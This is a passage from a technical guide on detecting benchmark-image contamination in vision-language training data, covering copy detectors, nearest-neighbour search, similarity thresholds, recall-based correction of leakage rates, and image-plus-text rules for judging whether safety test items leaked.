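| Flips | Fails unless the search includes flipped versions | Good on horizontal flips | Weak | Finds examples |
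| Recolouring | Can fail | Better than ResNet, behind DINOv2 | Best of three | Finds examples |
| Overlaid text | – | – | – | Finds examples with watermarks |
| Collages | – | – | – | Similarity is a poor guide to how much is copied |
| Screenshots | – | – | – | – |
| Restyling | – | – | – | – |

The CLIP and DINOv2 columns come from the Flickr30k test. The hash results for resizing and flips come from measurements by McKeown and Buchanan and by Adimoolam and colleagues. The other hash results, and all the SSCD results except the one for collages, come from Aubin and colleagues, who inspected pairs of images at different levels of similarity. Their examples show that SSCD can find altered copies, but not what share it misses.

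The edits marked with dashes have no results, but they are common in practice. Pizzi and colleagues give phone screenshots as an example of how people alter images without meaning to hide anything. Image generators have made it easy to restyle images, for example by redrawing a photograph as a cartoon. An auditor who expects either kind of edit should make examples and test the detector on them.

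*The Persistence of Cultural Memory* (2025), a study of how image generators reuse well-known pictures, tested SSCD on collages. It used patches from each of 100 pictures to replace all, half, a quarter or none of another image. SSCD could detect a broad resemblance, but its similarity score did not reliably measure how much had been copied. An auditor therefore cannot assume that a pair scoring 0.8 shares more of the picture than a pair scoring 0.6.

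### A picture pasted onto a larger canvas

Many safety test items place a picture on a larger canvas with text. Memes do this, and so does the third version of each MM-SafetyBench item, which shows a generated picture above a rendered phrase. This edit is an insertion, the hardest kind for detectors in the 2021 challenge, but a picture that fills half the canvas should be much easier to find than one in a corner.

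How much work the search takes depends on which image contains the other. If the test image is the canvas and the training data contain the plain photograph, the auditor can crop the photograph out of the test image and search for both versions. This takes little work because safety tests usually have a few thousand images at most. The cropped version is also less likely to match other memes that only share the template. MM-SafetyBench needs no cropping because the first version of each item is the picture alone.

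If the training data contain the canvas and the test image is the plain photograph, the auditor would have to crop the training images. Storing SSCD descriptors for each whole image and its four quarters would increase the space needed for 407 million images from 834 gigabytes to about 4.2 terabytes. It would take less storage to paste each test picture into a few typical layouts, such as a meme template and a phone screen, and search for the resulting images. Training on such layouts helped the challenge entries, but none of these studies tested searching this way.

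### Generated images that imitate a training image

An image generator can produce a picture that closely resembles one of its training images without being an edited version of it. Researchers studying diffusion models, the most common kind of image generator, have used copy detectors to look for such pictures.

*Diffusion Art or Digital Forgery?* (2022) found blatant copying in models trained on only 300 or 3,000 celebrity photographs. To judge whether a generated image was unusually close to the training data, the paper also measured how similar random training images were to their nearest neighbours in the same set. An auditor can use this baseline too. If the test images have much closer matches in the corpus than ordinary images do, some of them are probably copies.

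Large models copy less often. *Understanding and Mitigating Copying in Diffusion Models* (2023) ran 100,000 prompts from real users through Stable Diffusion 2.1 and used SSCD to compare the generated images with about 400 million training images. About 1.2% of the generated images had a similarity above 0.5. Some of these were false alarms, such as pictures with a simple texture. But the search covered only about 40% of the training data, so it may have missed some copies.

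This matters for safety tests made with image generators. Their pictures are newer than much of the training data but can still reproduce older photographs that a vision-language model has seen. At a rate of 1.2%, about 20 of MM-SafetyBench's 1,680 Stable Diffusion pictures would have a similarity above 0.5 to an image in the part of the data searched. This is a rough estimate, because the benchmark uses different prompts and may use a different version of the generator.

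*Mitigating Memorization in Text-to-Image Diffusion via Region-Aware Prompt Augmentation* (2026) treats style copies as a separate category. These are generated images that keep the overall look or texture of a training image but show different objects or a different layout. The paper's detector combines one descriptor for small regions, one for the whole image (from CLIP) and one for texture. Its test set has about 200 style copies but only about 25 exact ones. The images that are not copies were chosen at random from the same class, so the set is a weak test of whether the detector can reject close look-alikes.

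Wang and colleagues also adapted their AnyPattern network to search by style. They generated about 1.8 million images and searched them for the closest matches to particular artists' styles. The top results shared the artists' colours, textures and themes, though the researchers judged this only by eye. In a contamination audit, such a search would mostly return images that share no content with the test item.

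*EditTrack* (2025) presents a method for deciding whether an AI editing model produced one image from another. It runs the suspected original through an editing model again and looks for the traces that editing leaves. This could help an auditor check whether an image is a restyled copy, but the auditor must already have a candidate original because the method can't search for one.

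## Searching millions of images, setting a threshold and checking the matches

An audit that looks for 1,000 test images in LAION's smaller collection has to cover 407 billion pairs. A typical audit has seven steps:

1. Resize and prepare all the images in the same way.
2. Compute a descriptor for each image.
3. Build an index, a data structure that quickly finds the stored descriptors closest to a given one.
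4. Look up each test image in the index.
5. Keep the closest few matches for each test image.
6. Discard the matches that score below a threshold.
7. Inspect the remaining pairs, or a sample of them, by eye.

The first step is easy to get wrong when the descriptors come from someone else. LAION supplies CLIP descriptors for its images, but Ramos and colleagues found that these did not fully match the ones they computed with CLIP's official code. They had to rescale the test images the same way as clip-retrieval, an open-source search tool. An auditor can check for this by recomputing the descriptors of a few training images and comparing them with the supplied ones. The similarity should be almost exactly 1.

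The threshold is necessary because a search always returns a closest match, even if the collection contains no copy. *Which Dwarf Is This?* (2026), a study of recognizing nearly identical statues, notes that a photograph of a statue outside the collection still gets a confident-looking answer.

### Exact and approximate search

Exact search compares each test image with every training image. *The Faiss library* (Douze, Johnson and colleagues, 2024) describes a popular program for searching descriptors and reports that exact search becomes too slow for large datasets. But a safety test has few images, so exact search may still be practical. With descriptors of 512 numbers, 407 billion comparisons take about 208 trillion multiplications, which a graphics processor doing 10 trillion per second would finish in about 21 seconds. Reading 834 gigabytes of descriptors from storage would take longer,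 about 14 minutes at 1 gigabyte per second.

An auditor can also reverse the search by keeping the test descriptors in memory and checking the training images one after another. *FineVision* used this approach to find each training image's highest similarity to any image in the 66 test sets. *MoLE* (2026), a paper on visual reasoning, describes checking each training sample against POPE and four other benchmarks as the program draws it for training. The program should record which test image each training image matched, or the auditor will be able to report only the share of training images that matched.

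Approximate search is useful when there are many test images or too little memory. Ramos and colleagues, for example, searched LAION for more than 400,000 test images. The usual method, called an inverted file, sorts the training descriptors into clusters and stores the centre of each one. For each test image, the program finds the nearest centres and searches only those clusters. With *N* training images in *K* clusters of equal size, of which the program visits *P*, the number of comparisons per test image is

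*K* + *P* · *N* / *K*

For 407 million images in 300,000 clusters, visiting 64 clusters takes about 387,000 comparisons, roughly a thousandth of an exact search.

This method misses a copy if it is in a cluster the program does not search. Suppose the exam-paper photograph falls in a cluster of documents, close to the boundary with a cluster of desks. A cropped copy that shows more desk than paper could fall in the desk cluster. If the program searches only the document cluster, it never compares the two images, however similar they are. Edited copies are more likely to be missed than identical ones, because an identical copy has the same descriptor and so belongs to the same cluster.

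Visiting more clusters finds more of the lost matches but takes longer. In one speed test, Douze and colleagues set the number of clusters so that the search found the true nearest neighbour 90% of the time. If a descriptor scores 70% of copies above the threshold and the index returns 90% of those, the audit finds only 63% of the copies.

Compression can also lose matches. A common method, product quantization, cuts each descriptor into pieces and replaces each piece with the closest entry in a small table. With 64 pieces of one byte each, 407 million descriptors take up about 26 gigabytes instead of 834. But similarities computed from the compressed descriptors are approximate, so a pair with a true similarity of 0.96 might score 0.94 and fall below a threshold of 0.95. To avoid this, the auditor can use the compressed index to pick a generous shortlist, then recompute those similarities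 from the full descriptors.

Ramos and colleagues found that a single index over LAION retrieved matches poorly, which they attributed to its size. They split the collection into parts of a million images and built an index for each, about 400 in total. This probably helped because the program then had to search some clusters in every part, and so examined more of the collection. An auditor can test an index by running an exact search for a few hundred test images and counting how many of its matches the index also returns.

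### False matches in a large search

At their looser CLIP threshold of 0.95, Ramos and colleagues recovered every unedited photograph but only 16% of the edited ones. They used exact search, so none of the misses came from an approximate index.

The result looks much better as the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which was 0.98 for the edited photographs. The ROC curve plots the share of true pairs above the threshold against the share of false pairs above it, for every possible threshold. The area under it is the probability that a randomly chosen true pair scores higher than a randomly chosen false pair. AUC is a poor guide to a large search, because a copy has to stand out from hundreds of millions of other images. A threshold that let through 1% of false pairs would give each test image about 4 million false matches in LAION.

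At a threshold of 0.95, the false positive rate was at most 2.08 × 10⁻⁷ per pair. Across 407 billion pairs, that rate would produce up to about 85,000 false matches, or 85 for each of the 1,000 test images. A reviewer spending five seconds on each pair would need about 118 hours to check that many.

That figure is only a warning about scale, since Ramos and colleagues measured the rate on Flickr30k and it may be different elsewhere. The Flickr30k search covered about 159 million pairs, so the rate corresponds to only about 33 false ones. Their search of LAION suggests that false matches were either much rarer there or concentrated on a small number of test images. With 85 false matches per image, evenly spread, almost every test image would have been flagged, but they flagged at most about 11% of any benchmark.

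### Why there is no standard threshold

Published thresholds vary widely, even for the same descriptor. *ViCo* (2026), a paper on turning pictures of charts into code, describes one of the loosest. It removed any training chart that had the same file hash as a test chart, a pHash within 4 bits, or a CLIP similarity of at least 0.88. It also removed some charts from the same source paper as a test chart.

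| Work | Descriptor | Threshold | What happened to the matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ramos and colleagues | CLIP | 0.98 (identical), 0.95 (nearly identical) | Counted as leaked |
| *ViCo* | CLIP (a larger version) | 0.88 | Removed from the training data |
| *FineVision* | SSCD | 0.95 | Flagged but kept in the released data |
| *ViCLIP-OT* | SSCD | 0.80 | Removed from the evaluation data |
| Aubin and colleagues | SSCD | 0.75 | One image per group kept, the rest removed |

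Thresholds vary partly because the teams wanted to do different things with the matches. Removing a few unrelated charts from a training set does little harm, so a loose threshold makes sense for *ViCo*. The same threshold would inflate a leakage rate, because every unrelated chart it matched would count as a leak.

How well a threshold works also depends on the type of image. *FineVision* uses a similarity threshold of 0.95, chosen by manual tuning. The search wrongly flagged charts made from the same template but with different numbers, which scored just above the threshold, and missed matching hand drawings, which scored just below it.

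One way to deal with this is to use more than one threshold. *GPIC* (2026), which describes an image collection for training generators, removed every group of images with a similarity of at least 0.9625. Between 0.9 and 0.9625, it removed only groups of five or more. An auditor could similarly accept the highest-scoring matches automatically and review the middle range by hand, or use separate thresholds for photographs and text.

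After removing duplicates from MONET by web address and pHash, Aubin and colleagues used SSCD to retrieve the 64 nearest neighbours of each remaining image. They had found that matching pHashes that differed by even 1 bit grouped unrelated pictures of stripes, or of small objects on a plain background.

They took their SSCD threshold of 0.75 from the descriptor's creators, who recommend it for 90% precision on DISC21. They checked it on their own images by looking at random pairs from each 0.05-wide band of similarity. Pairs above 0.75 were consistently near-duplicates, except for some images made from a shared template. Pairs below it were related but different, such as separate frames from one series.

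Precision is likely to be lower in a contamination audit than on DISC21 at the same threshold, because copies are rarer in the audit. One in five DISC21 queries has a copy to find. Suppose a DISC21 search returns 90 true copies and 10 false ones. If copies were ten times rarer, the same search would return 9 true copies and about 10 false ones, and precision would fall from 90% to about 47%.

### Reporting overlap at several thresholds

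An auditor can report the overlap at several thresholds instead of choosing one, and use human checks to interpret it. Rodriguez, Jian and colleagues (2024), in *An Open Dataset for Training Multimodal Models on Document and Code Tasks*, did this for BigDocs, their training set of document images, and for an older set, DocStruct4M. For each test image, they used CLIP descriptors to find the most similar training image. The table shows the share of test items with a match at or above each threshold, for DocVQA (questions about scanned documents) and ChartQA (questions about charts).

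| Threshold | DocVQA in BigDocs | DocVQA in DocStruct4M | ChartQA in BigDocs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.4% | 1.6% | 2.5% |
| 0.98 | 1.2% | 6.5% | 10% |
| 0.97 | 4.9% | 14% | 17% |
| 0.96 | 12% | 26% | 28% |
| 0.95 | 24% | 39% | 45% |

Lowering the threshold from 0.98 to 0.95 increases the measured overlap between DocVQA and BigDocs 20-fold. To check which figures were credible, a reviewer labelled the 200 DocVQA images with the closest matches in BigDocs and the 100 with the closest matches in DocStruct4M. The labels were "different", "same template" and "same document". Two scans of one memo counted as the same document even if one was stamped or cropped. Two copies of a form filled in by different people counted as the same template.

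Matches were mostly different documents below 0.96, but not above 0.98. Rodriguez and colleagues estimate that below 0.97, fewer than 1% of matches are the same document and fewer than 10% share a template. A threshold of 0.95 worked well for Ramos and colleagues on photographs, with the same size of CLIP model. The same threshold would flag about a quarter of DocVQA, mostly by mistake, because CLIP gives pairs of scanned pages much higher similarity scores than pairs of photographs.

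The labels also help decide how many matches to keep. Whenever the reviewer found the same document, it was the closest match, so one match per test image was enough to count documents. An auditor who expects look-alikes should still keep several, because an unrelated image with the same template could rank above a heavily edited copy.

### Memes and pictures of text

Memes and typographic images (pictures of rendered text) are likely to cause many false alarms in safety audits, because they share a layout but differ in their words. Two pictures of black text on white may differ by only a few letters, even when one is a harmful request and the other is harmless. SSCD is prone to this error, as shown by its high scores for unrelated bar charts and quotation cards.

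A useful second check, which Aubin and colleagues suggest for future work, is to read the text in both images with optical character recognition (OCR) and compare the words. A simple measure is the number of words that appear in both images divided by the number that appear in either. "How to pick a lock" and "How to bake a cake" share three of seven different words, a score of 0.43. A recompressed copy should score close to 1, or slightly lower if the OCR software misreads a word.

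The auditor should use this check to sort the matches, because different words do not always mean a false alarm:

| What the images share | Words | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| The same picture | Same | A copy |
| The same picture | Different | A near-duplicate with new text, such as a benign confounder in Hateful Memes |
| Only the layout | Same | A copy, or the same phrase rendered twice |
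| Only the layout | Different | A false alarm |

OCR is less reliable on decorative fonts, handwriting and very small images, so a reviewer should look at any pair where the software finds little text. The pipeline in *20/20 Vision Language Models* compares the questions that accompany the pictures as part of a joint image-and-text rule, which is different from comparing the words inside the pictures.

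### Inspecting the matches

A reviewer can look at every pair if there are only a few hundred matches. If there are more, software can do a first round of checks. *MoLE*'s pipeline uses descriptors only to find candidates. It computes them for six views of each image (the whole image, a central crop and four corner crops), so that a cropped copy has a better chance of matching. It then compares the whole images, or uses local features to line them up and compares the pixels where they overlap. It discards a training sample only if a candidate passes these checks.

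Aligning the pixels could also help with memes, since the pictures should then match and any new words should show up as differences. The choice of local features matters when images are very similar. In *Which Dwarf Is This?*, a learned matcher raised the strongest descriptor's accuracy by 2.0 points to 87.2%, while SIFT did not improve it.

Matches still need to be looked at, even when their similarity is very high. In *Measuring Pretraining Contamination in Public Medical Vision-Language Benchmarks*, Xu, Wu and Ryu (2026) compared medical test images with 1.85 million figures from medical papers. To set a threshold, they took 5,000 of those figures, measured how similar each was to its nearest neighbour in the rest of the collection, and chose the value that only 1% exceeded. The threshold was about 0.982 for one descriptor and 0.985 for another.

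The first descriptor flagged 19.8% of the images in SLAKE, a set of questions about medical scans, and the second flagged 4.2%. Xu and colleagues then inspected all 20 images that met their strict criterion. Apart from one unclear case, the matches were scans of different patients, taken with the same method and from the same angle. The researchers concluded that the overlap reflected similar sources rather than copied images.

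They had also searched for 2,000 paintings as a control, and none was flagged. Control images of a different kind from the test images can therefore make a search look more reliable than it is. For a test made of memes, the controls should be memes that the auditor knows are newer than the training data.

The reviewer should also label some pairs just below the threshold to see which copies it excludes. If there are too many pairs to label, a random sample from each similarity band works better than the highest-scoring pairs alone, which are the most likely to be copies. It helps if two people label the same pairs independently, because a copy can be hard to tell from a second photograph of the same scene.

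### Measuring recall and correcting the estimate

A raw leakage rate includes false alarms and leaves out copies the search missed. To correct it, the auditor needs to measure both errors on the actual collection.

To measure recall, the auditor can plant edited copies of some test images in the full collection before indexing it. If the search returns 120 of 200 planted copies above the threshold, recall is 60%, with a 95% margin of error of about 7 points. This recall figure reflects the combined losses from the descriptor, the index and the threshold. The auditor must leave the planted copies out of the leakage rate.

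Recall depends on how many copies were edited and how. At Ramos and colleagues' threshold of 0.95, recall would be 16% if all the copies were edited like the photographs in their test, and 58% if half were edited that way and half were untouched.

The image-level false alarm rate is the share of test images without a copy that the search flags anyway. Searching for control images measures it directly. Pair-level tests are much less useful here because a false alarm rate of 0.2% in a collection of 407 million images allows only about one false match per 200 billion pairs, if false matches are evenly spread. Flickr30k's 159 million pairs are far too few to measure such a low rate.

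Let *p* be the true leakage rate, *q* the flagged share, *R* the recall and *F* the image-level false alarm rate. The flagged images are the copies that the search finds plus the false alarms among the rest:

*q* = *p* · *R* + (1 − *p*) · *F*

Solving for *p* gives

*p* = (*q* − *F*) / (*R* − *F*)

Suppose the search flags 2% of the test images, with a recall of 60% and a false alarm rate of 0.2%. The estimated share of test images with a copy in the training data is (0.02 − 0.002) / (0.60 − 0.002), or about 3.0%. In a test of 1,000 images, that is about 30 images. The search finds 18 of them and adds 2 false alarms, for a total of 20 flagged images.

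The corrected figure is sensitive to the measured errors:

| Flagged | Recall | False alarm rate | Corrected leakage rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 90% | 0.2% | 2.0% |
| 2% | 60% | 0.2% | 3.0% |
| 2% | 16% | 0.2% | 11.4% |
| 2% | 60% | 1% | 1.7% |
| 2% | 60% | 2% | 0% |

Even if recall and the false alarm rate are known exactly, chance leaves a 95% range of roughly 1.7% to 4.8% for the corrected rate when 20 of 1,000 images are flagged. If reviewers have checked every flagged image and removed the false alarms, the corrected rate is the confirmed share divided by recall. In this example, 1.8% divided by 0.60 again gives 3.0%.

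The auditor should set the threshold before seeing the results, to avoid choosing one that gives a convenient answer. *Concentration, Not Uncertainty* (2026), a paper on detecting camouflaged animals, set its thresholds on 41 known pairs of copies and 4,000 random pairs before scoring the images in question. The known copies came from an earlier search for files with identical dimensions, so they were probably easier to find than cropped or resized ones. Even if none of the 4,000 random pairs had matched, the false positive rate could have been as high as about 1 in 1,300.

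The paper lists 16 of the images for which neither search found a partner as "UNCHECKED, not clean". This is sensible, because a correction can estimate how many copies a search missed but not which test images they belong to.

### Searching without exchanging images

The owner of a private safety test can send a developer descriptors instead of images, as with perceptual hashes. This also suits tests kept secret so that developers cannot train on them. Descriptors for 1,000 images take about 2 megabytes.

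*FineVision* released such a file of SSCD descriptors. With it and the released search program, a developer can check a new training set against all 66 benchmarks without downloading or reprocessing the benchmark images.

Both sides can compute descriptors for a few public images and compare the results to confirm that they use the same model and image preparation. The owner can also send descriptors of edited copies for the developer to add to the index, and mix control images in with the test images. They can then measure recall and false alarms without revealing any images.

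Checking the matches is harder, because neither side can see both images. The developer could show the owner the few training images that matched, or both could send the matched images to a reviewer they trust. If neither is possible, they should report the matches as unconfirmed. Like hashes, descriptors may reveal something about the images, and a developer could also use them to find and train on similar ones. The two sides should agree on who may keep the file, and for what purpose, before they exchange it.

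## Deciding which matches count as contamination

Suppose a safety test and the training data share a photograph of an exam paper. The training data caption it "An exam paper on a desk", while the test pairs it with the request "Write out the answers to these questions for me." Researchers disagree about whether this test item is contaminated. Some count every test item whose image appears in the training data, while others count an item only if its question and answer appear there too.

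If contamination means a copy close enough to affect the score, the dispute is about whether an image alone can affect the score. The choice of rule can change the measured contamination a lot. *Building and better understanding vision-language models* (Laurençon, Marafioti and colleagues, 2024) found that at least 6.6% of the questions in MathVista, a benchmark of mathematical questions about images, use images from the training parts of datasets that developers often use for fine-tuning. Only 2.2% share both the image and a very similar question, so the remaining 4.4% count as contaminated only if a matching image is enough.

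### The joint rule

The most detailed version of the second rule comes from the data curation company DatologyAI, whose team describes it in *20/20 Vision Language Models*. A training document *t* is contaminated by a test item *e* if

sim(*t*, *e*) ≥ 0.95 and *C*(*e* → *t*) ≥ 0.8

Here sim is the cosine similarity between the DINOv2 descriptors of the two images, and *C* is the containment of the test text in the training text:

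*C*(*e* → *t*) = |*N*(*e*) ∩ *N*(*t*)| / |*N*(*e*)|

*N*(*e*) is the set of word n-grams (runs of *n* consecutive words) in the test item's combined question and answer. *n* is four, or three if the test text has fewer than ten words. *C* is the share of these n-grams that also appear in the training text.

The program applies the rule in two stages, with the cheaper image check first:

1. Find the highest similarity between any image in the training document and any test image. If it is below 0.95, keep the document.
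2. Otherwise, compute the containment of every test item's text in the document. Remove the document if any score is 0.8 or higher.

The second stage compares a document's text with every test item because several items can share an image. In AI2D, a benchmark of questions about diagrams, the closest image match may belong to one question while the training text matches another question about the same diagram. This makes the procedure looser than the formula, because it also removes a document whose image matches one test item and whose text matches a different item with a different image.

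### A containment score by hand

Suppose the reference response to the exam-paper request is "I can't help with that." The request has nine words and the response has five, so the joined text has 14 words and 11 four-word runs. Six runs are inside the request (the first is "write out the answers"), two are inside the response, and three span both, such as "for me I can't".

If a 103-word training document contains the whole exchange, all 11 runs appear in it and the containment is 11/11, or 1. If the document's image also matches, the program removes the document. Measuring in the other direction would give a score of only 0.11, because 11 of the document's 100 runs appear in the test text. Containment is one-way because training documents often include a test question and answer within longer text, such as worked reasoning, and the extra words would lower the score enough that the copy could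 be missed.

The runs that cross from question to answer help to distinguish a particular test item from a stock question, but a small change in wording can break them. If the training response is "Sorry, I can't help with that", the extra word breaks all three, the score falls to 8/11 (0.73), and the program keeps the document. The model would then train on the test photograph, the test request and a refusal.

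Long requests cause the opposite error. With a 30-word request and the same five-word refusal, 27 of the 32 runs are inside the request. A training document with the same request and a fully compliant answer would score at least 0.84, so the program would remove it as a copy even though it would train the model to comply rather than refuse.

### Exceptions where text is a poor guide

The DatologyAI team adjusts the text threshold for some benchmarks. They try values from 0.4 to 1.0 and have a language model judge a sample of the flagged pairs. They lower the threshold for benchmarks with long blocks of standard instructions and for what they call fact dumps, where the training text presumably gives the answer among many other facts.

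Some benchmarks have no useful text. For RefCOCO, PixMo and most tests of scenes and spatial relations, the team therefore drops the text condition from its joint rule and requires only an image similarity of at least 0.995.

Many safety tests cannot be checked for contamination by text alone. *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) pairs each of about 4,800 images with the same request for detailed steps to perform the activity shown. A training document containing that request would match the text of every item, so only the image check could tell the items apart. FigStep puts the harmful instruction inside the picture, where a search of the accompanying text will not find it.

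A threshold of 0.995 is too high for these tests because it would miss most edited copies. For pictures of text, the auditor could instead extract the words with OCR and include them in the containment score.

### The case for counting images alone

Ramos and colleagues recommend removing shared images from the training set, or from the test set if that is impossible, regardless of the text paired with them. Laurençon and colleagues advise researchers to keep benchmark images out of supervised fine-tuning data. They argue that training on examples similar to those in the benchmark can raise a model's score without showing that the model will do well in real use.

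One reason to count a match on the image alone as contamination is that a model may learn something useful about a picture without seeing the test question. Ramos and colleagues found higher scores on shared images even for a model that had not trained on the benchmark's labels. But that model had trained on web captions, and a caption that names the object in a photograph is almost a label.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic Multimodal Evaluation with Flexible Complexity by Vision-Language Bootstrapping*, use a middle rule that covers such captions. When a training image matches a test image, they ask GPT-4 whether the training caption is enough to infer the test answer. If it is, they count the pair as image-text contamination, even if the test question never appears. The highest image match rate they found for a benchmark was 84.46%, and the highest image-text rate was 33.13%.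 The first figure probably includes many lookalikes, because they accept any pair with a CLIP similarity above 0.9.

Removing matched images can also leave the training set almost the same size. *MoLE* describes drawing a replacement for each training record removed because of an image match, so the amount of training data stays the same. *M3OPD-Reasoner* (2026), a recipe for training reasoning models, lists text matches and image matches as separate checks, which suggests that either is enough to remove a row. Together, these checks removed only 203 of about 1.35 million fine-tuning rows.

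Separate checks can also miss matches. *M3OPD-Reasoner* excludes questions shorter than 50 characters from its text search, presumably because short questions are often generic. The exam-paper request has 48 characters, so only the image check could catch it.

### The case for keeping images with new questions

The DatologyAI team replies that datasets often reuse an image with new questions and answers, and that the resulting examples are legitimate training data. Learning to count the chairs in a photo does not teach a model the answer to a test question about the photo's lighting. The team's rule removed 0.19% of the training documents, and an image-only rule with the same threshold would have removed at least as many.

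*FineVision* takes a similar view of individual matches, but retraining without the flagged images lowered the model's average score by 1.6 percentage points. This drop doesn't settle the dispute, because some of the flagged images may have appeared in the training data with their test questions.

An image-only rule can also remove many test images. *ViCLIP-OT* kept its training set intact because data was scarce, and lost so many KTVIC test images that it also used KTVIC's training images for evaluation, after removing the duplicates.

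The two sides are partly answering different questions. Someone preparing training data has to decide which documents to discard, and the joint rule avoids discarding useful ones. An auditor wants to know which test results to trust and can exclude a test item without discarding any training data, so it makes sense for an audit to start with every image match and use the text to judge how serious each one is.

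### Four ways a safety image can appear in training

The text matters especially in safety tests because it can raise or lower the score. The table shows the results of both rules for the exam-paper item, where the right response is to decline. The containment scores are based on the short refusal used above.

| What came with the photograph in training | Image-only rule | Joint rule | Likely effect on the safety score |
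|---|---|---|---|
| A plain caption | Flags | Does not flag (0 of 11 runs) | Small, in either direction |
| A harmless question and a helpful answer | Flags | Does not flag (0 of 11) | Looks less safe, if it changes |
| A refusal to another request | Flags | Does not flag (2 of 11) | Looks safer |
| The same request and the same refusal | Flags | Flags (11 of 11) | Looks safer |

The last column is inferred, since none of these studies trained a model on all four versions and compared the results. In the nearest experiment, on image classification, Ramos and colleagues found that classifiers correctly labelled all 11 identical shared images whose training and test labels agreed, but only about 30% of the 778 whose labels differed. The output a model learned for an image can evidently matter more than whether the image was in its training data.

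A plain caption could help the model recognize the exam paper and so notice that it should decline. Recognizing it could also make the model better at answering the questions. The effect is probably larger if the caption mentions the header "Not to be opened before Monday", because the right response depends on that header. Yang and colleagues' middle rule could flag that caption but not "An exam paper on a desk".

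Suppose the training data pair the photograph with a helpful answer, such as "Chemistry" in response to a question about which subject the paper covers. The model may come to treat the photograph as something to help with, which would raise its attack success rate but reduce over-refusal. An answer that complies with the unsafe test request would probably have a stronger effect. The joint rule can miss that answer too, because the containment could be as low as 6/11 for a request this short.

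Some indirect evidence suggests that compliant examples weaken refusals. Zong and colleagues retrained LLaVA-v1.5-7B without the training samples that a classifier had marked as harmful. The share of unsafe text questions the model answered fell from 26.5% to 22.5%, still well above the rate for the language model it was built from. The experiment did not involve shared test images or harmless answers.

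The joint rule's most important gap for safety tests is a training example in which the model refuses a different request about the same image. Suppose an example contains a request to copy a signature from the exam paper, followed by a refusal. If the model learns to associate the photograph with refusal, it will look safer on the test item, even though it never saw the test request.

The strength of the association may depend on the other examples. VLGuard pairs each harmless image with one request to answer and one to decline, so the image alone does not predict the response. Each harmful image has only one request, and the response explains what is wrong with the image, so a model could learn to decline whenever it sees that image. It could instead learn from the wording of the request. *Safety Mirage* (2025) reports that safety fine-tuning can tie refusals to superficial features of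 the request, such as particular words.

**A match with the same refusal** is full leakage, and both rules flag it. A good result on the item is then weak evidence of how the model treats new images. The joint rule can still miss a reworded refusal, as the "Sorry" example shows.

In all four cases, the size of the effect probably depends on whether the harm is in the words or in the picture. Li and colleagues tested ten models and found that refusals depended mainly on the text. With openly harmful requests, five of the models refused more than 90% of the time whatever the image, so a shared image could raise their scores only slightly. With the neutral request for steps, refusal rates for harmful pictures ranged from about 10% to 93%. A shared image could matter more there, and in items like the exam paper, where the request looks harmless without the picture.

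### Grading the matches

An auditor can avoid choosing one rule for every reader by giving each confirmed image match a grade, based on the text that came with the image in training:

| Grade | Text in training | Image-only rule | Joint rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing that helps to determine the right response | Counts | Does not count |
| 2 | A caption or label that gives away the right response | Counts | Does not count |
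| 3 | A different request, with a response | Counts | Does not count |
| 4 | The same request, with the opposite response | Counts | Depends on the lengths of the texts |
| 5 | The same request, with the same kind of response | Counts | Counts if the wording is close |

For safety tests, comparing the requests and the responses separately is better than joining them. The auditor can use containment to compare the requests, then record whether the model's training response complied or declined. This puts a reworded refusal in grade 5 and a compliant answer in grade 4, however long the texts are. The report should also give the containment score for the joined text, so that readers can apply the DatologyAI rule exactly.

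For grade 3 matches as well, the auditor should note whether the training response complied or declined, because compliance and refusal could move the score in opposite directions. The auditor should also record the training stage and whether an edit to the image changed which response is right, as in the image pairs of Wu and colleagues. If a test image has several matches, it should get the highest grade among them, with a note if the training responses conflict.

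Suppose an audit of 1,000 test images finds 25 in grade 1, five in grade 2, six in grade 3, one in grade 4 and three in grade 5. The image-only leakage rate counts all 40 shared images, so it is 4%. If the three grade 5 matches have close wording and the grade 4 match falls below the text threshold, the joint rule counts only those three, and the rate is 0.3%.

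## Leakage rates found in large datasets

Published leakage rates range from below 1% to above 90%. Much of this spread arises because researchers counted different things and defined a match differently. The rates come from capability benchmarks and tests of caption-scoring software, so applying them to safety evaluations is an inference.

### Early checks by model developers

The first checks came from teams examining their own training data, and Ramos and colleagues summarize three of them. In one, from 2018, Mahajan and colleagues searched a training set they had collected from Instagram for images from the validation sets of ImageNet, COCO, CUB (bird photographs) and Places (scenes). They compared images with RMAC, a descriptor built from a network's strongest responses in different regions of a picture, and reported an overlap of less than 1%.

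The 2021 CLIP paper used a duplicate detector trained by the model's developers to check 35 datasets, and reported overlaps with the training data of up to 21.5%. It detected no overlap in synthetic benchmarks or in benchmarks newer than the training data. Because 21.5% is the maximum, it is a poor guide to the rate in a typical dataset.

OpenCLIP's developers trained it on LAION's smaller collection, LAION-400M. Using pHash, they estimated that the collection contained between 1% and 5% of each benchmark's images. This search could easily have missed heavily cropped or recoloured copies.

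Ramos and colleagues point out that developers often concluded from such checks that leakage had little effect on their results. They argue for independent audits, partly because people now use these models and datasets for many tasks that the original checks did not cover.

### Test images found in LAION

Ramos and colleagues searched LAION-400M for test images from five collections, using CLIP thresholds of 0.98 for identical pairs and 0.95 for nearly identical ones.

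| Test images from | Share found in LAION-400M | Identical matches, as a share of test images |
|---|---|---|
| OpenImages | 10.67% | About 3% |
| TextCaps | 9.60% | About 3% |
| ImageNet | 4.64% | About 0.5% (validation images) |
| COCO | 4.59% | Under 3% |
| Flickr30k | 1.81% | About 0.7% |

Each match is either identical or nearly identical. In ImageNet, 271 of the 50,000 validation images had an identical match. For Flickr30k, the rate of identical matches is the total rate minus the 1.09% that were nearly identical. TextCaps takes its images from OpenImages, so their rates, the two highest, are not independent.

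These totals could be too low or too high. If half of the shared images were heavily edited, so that the search found only 58% of them, the true rate for ImageNet would be about 8%. But some of the near-identical matches are separate photographs rather than copies.

Smaller training sets also contain test images. The OpenImages training set includes identical copies of about 1.5% of COCO's test and validation images, perhaps because both collections come from Flickr. In Conceptual Captions, a set of about 3 million captioned web images, the rate of identical matches was below 1% for every benchmark.

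Ramos and colleagues found leakage within each of the five datasets they checked, although leakage within a single dataset should be easier to prevent. In ImageNet, 1.58% of validation images had an identical match in the training set and another 1.78% had a near-identical one. The figures for its test images were 1.54% and 1.95%. About 3% of images in COCO's 2017 validation set had a near-identical match. TextCaps had the lowest rate, at 0.69%, with no identical matches.

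### Rates for instruction data

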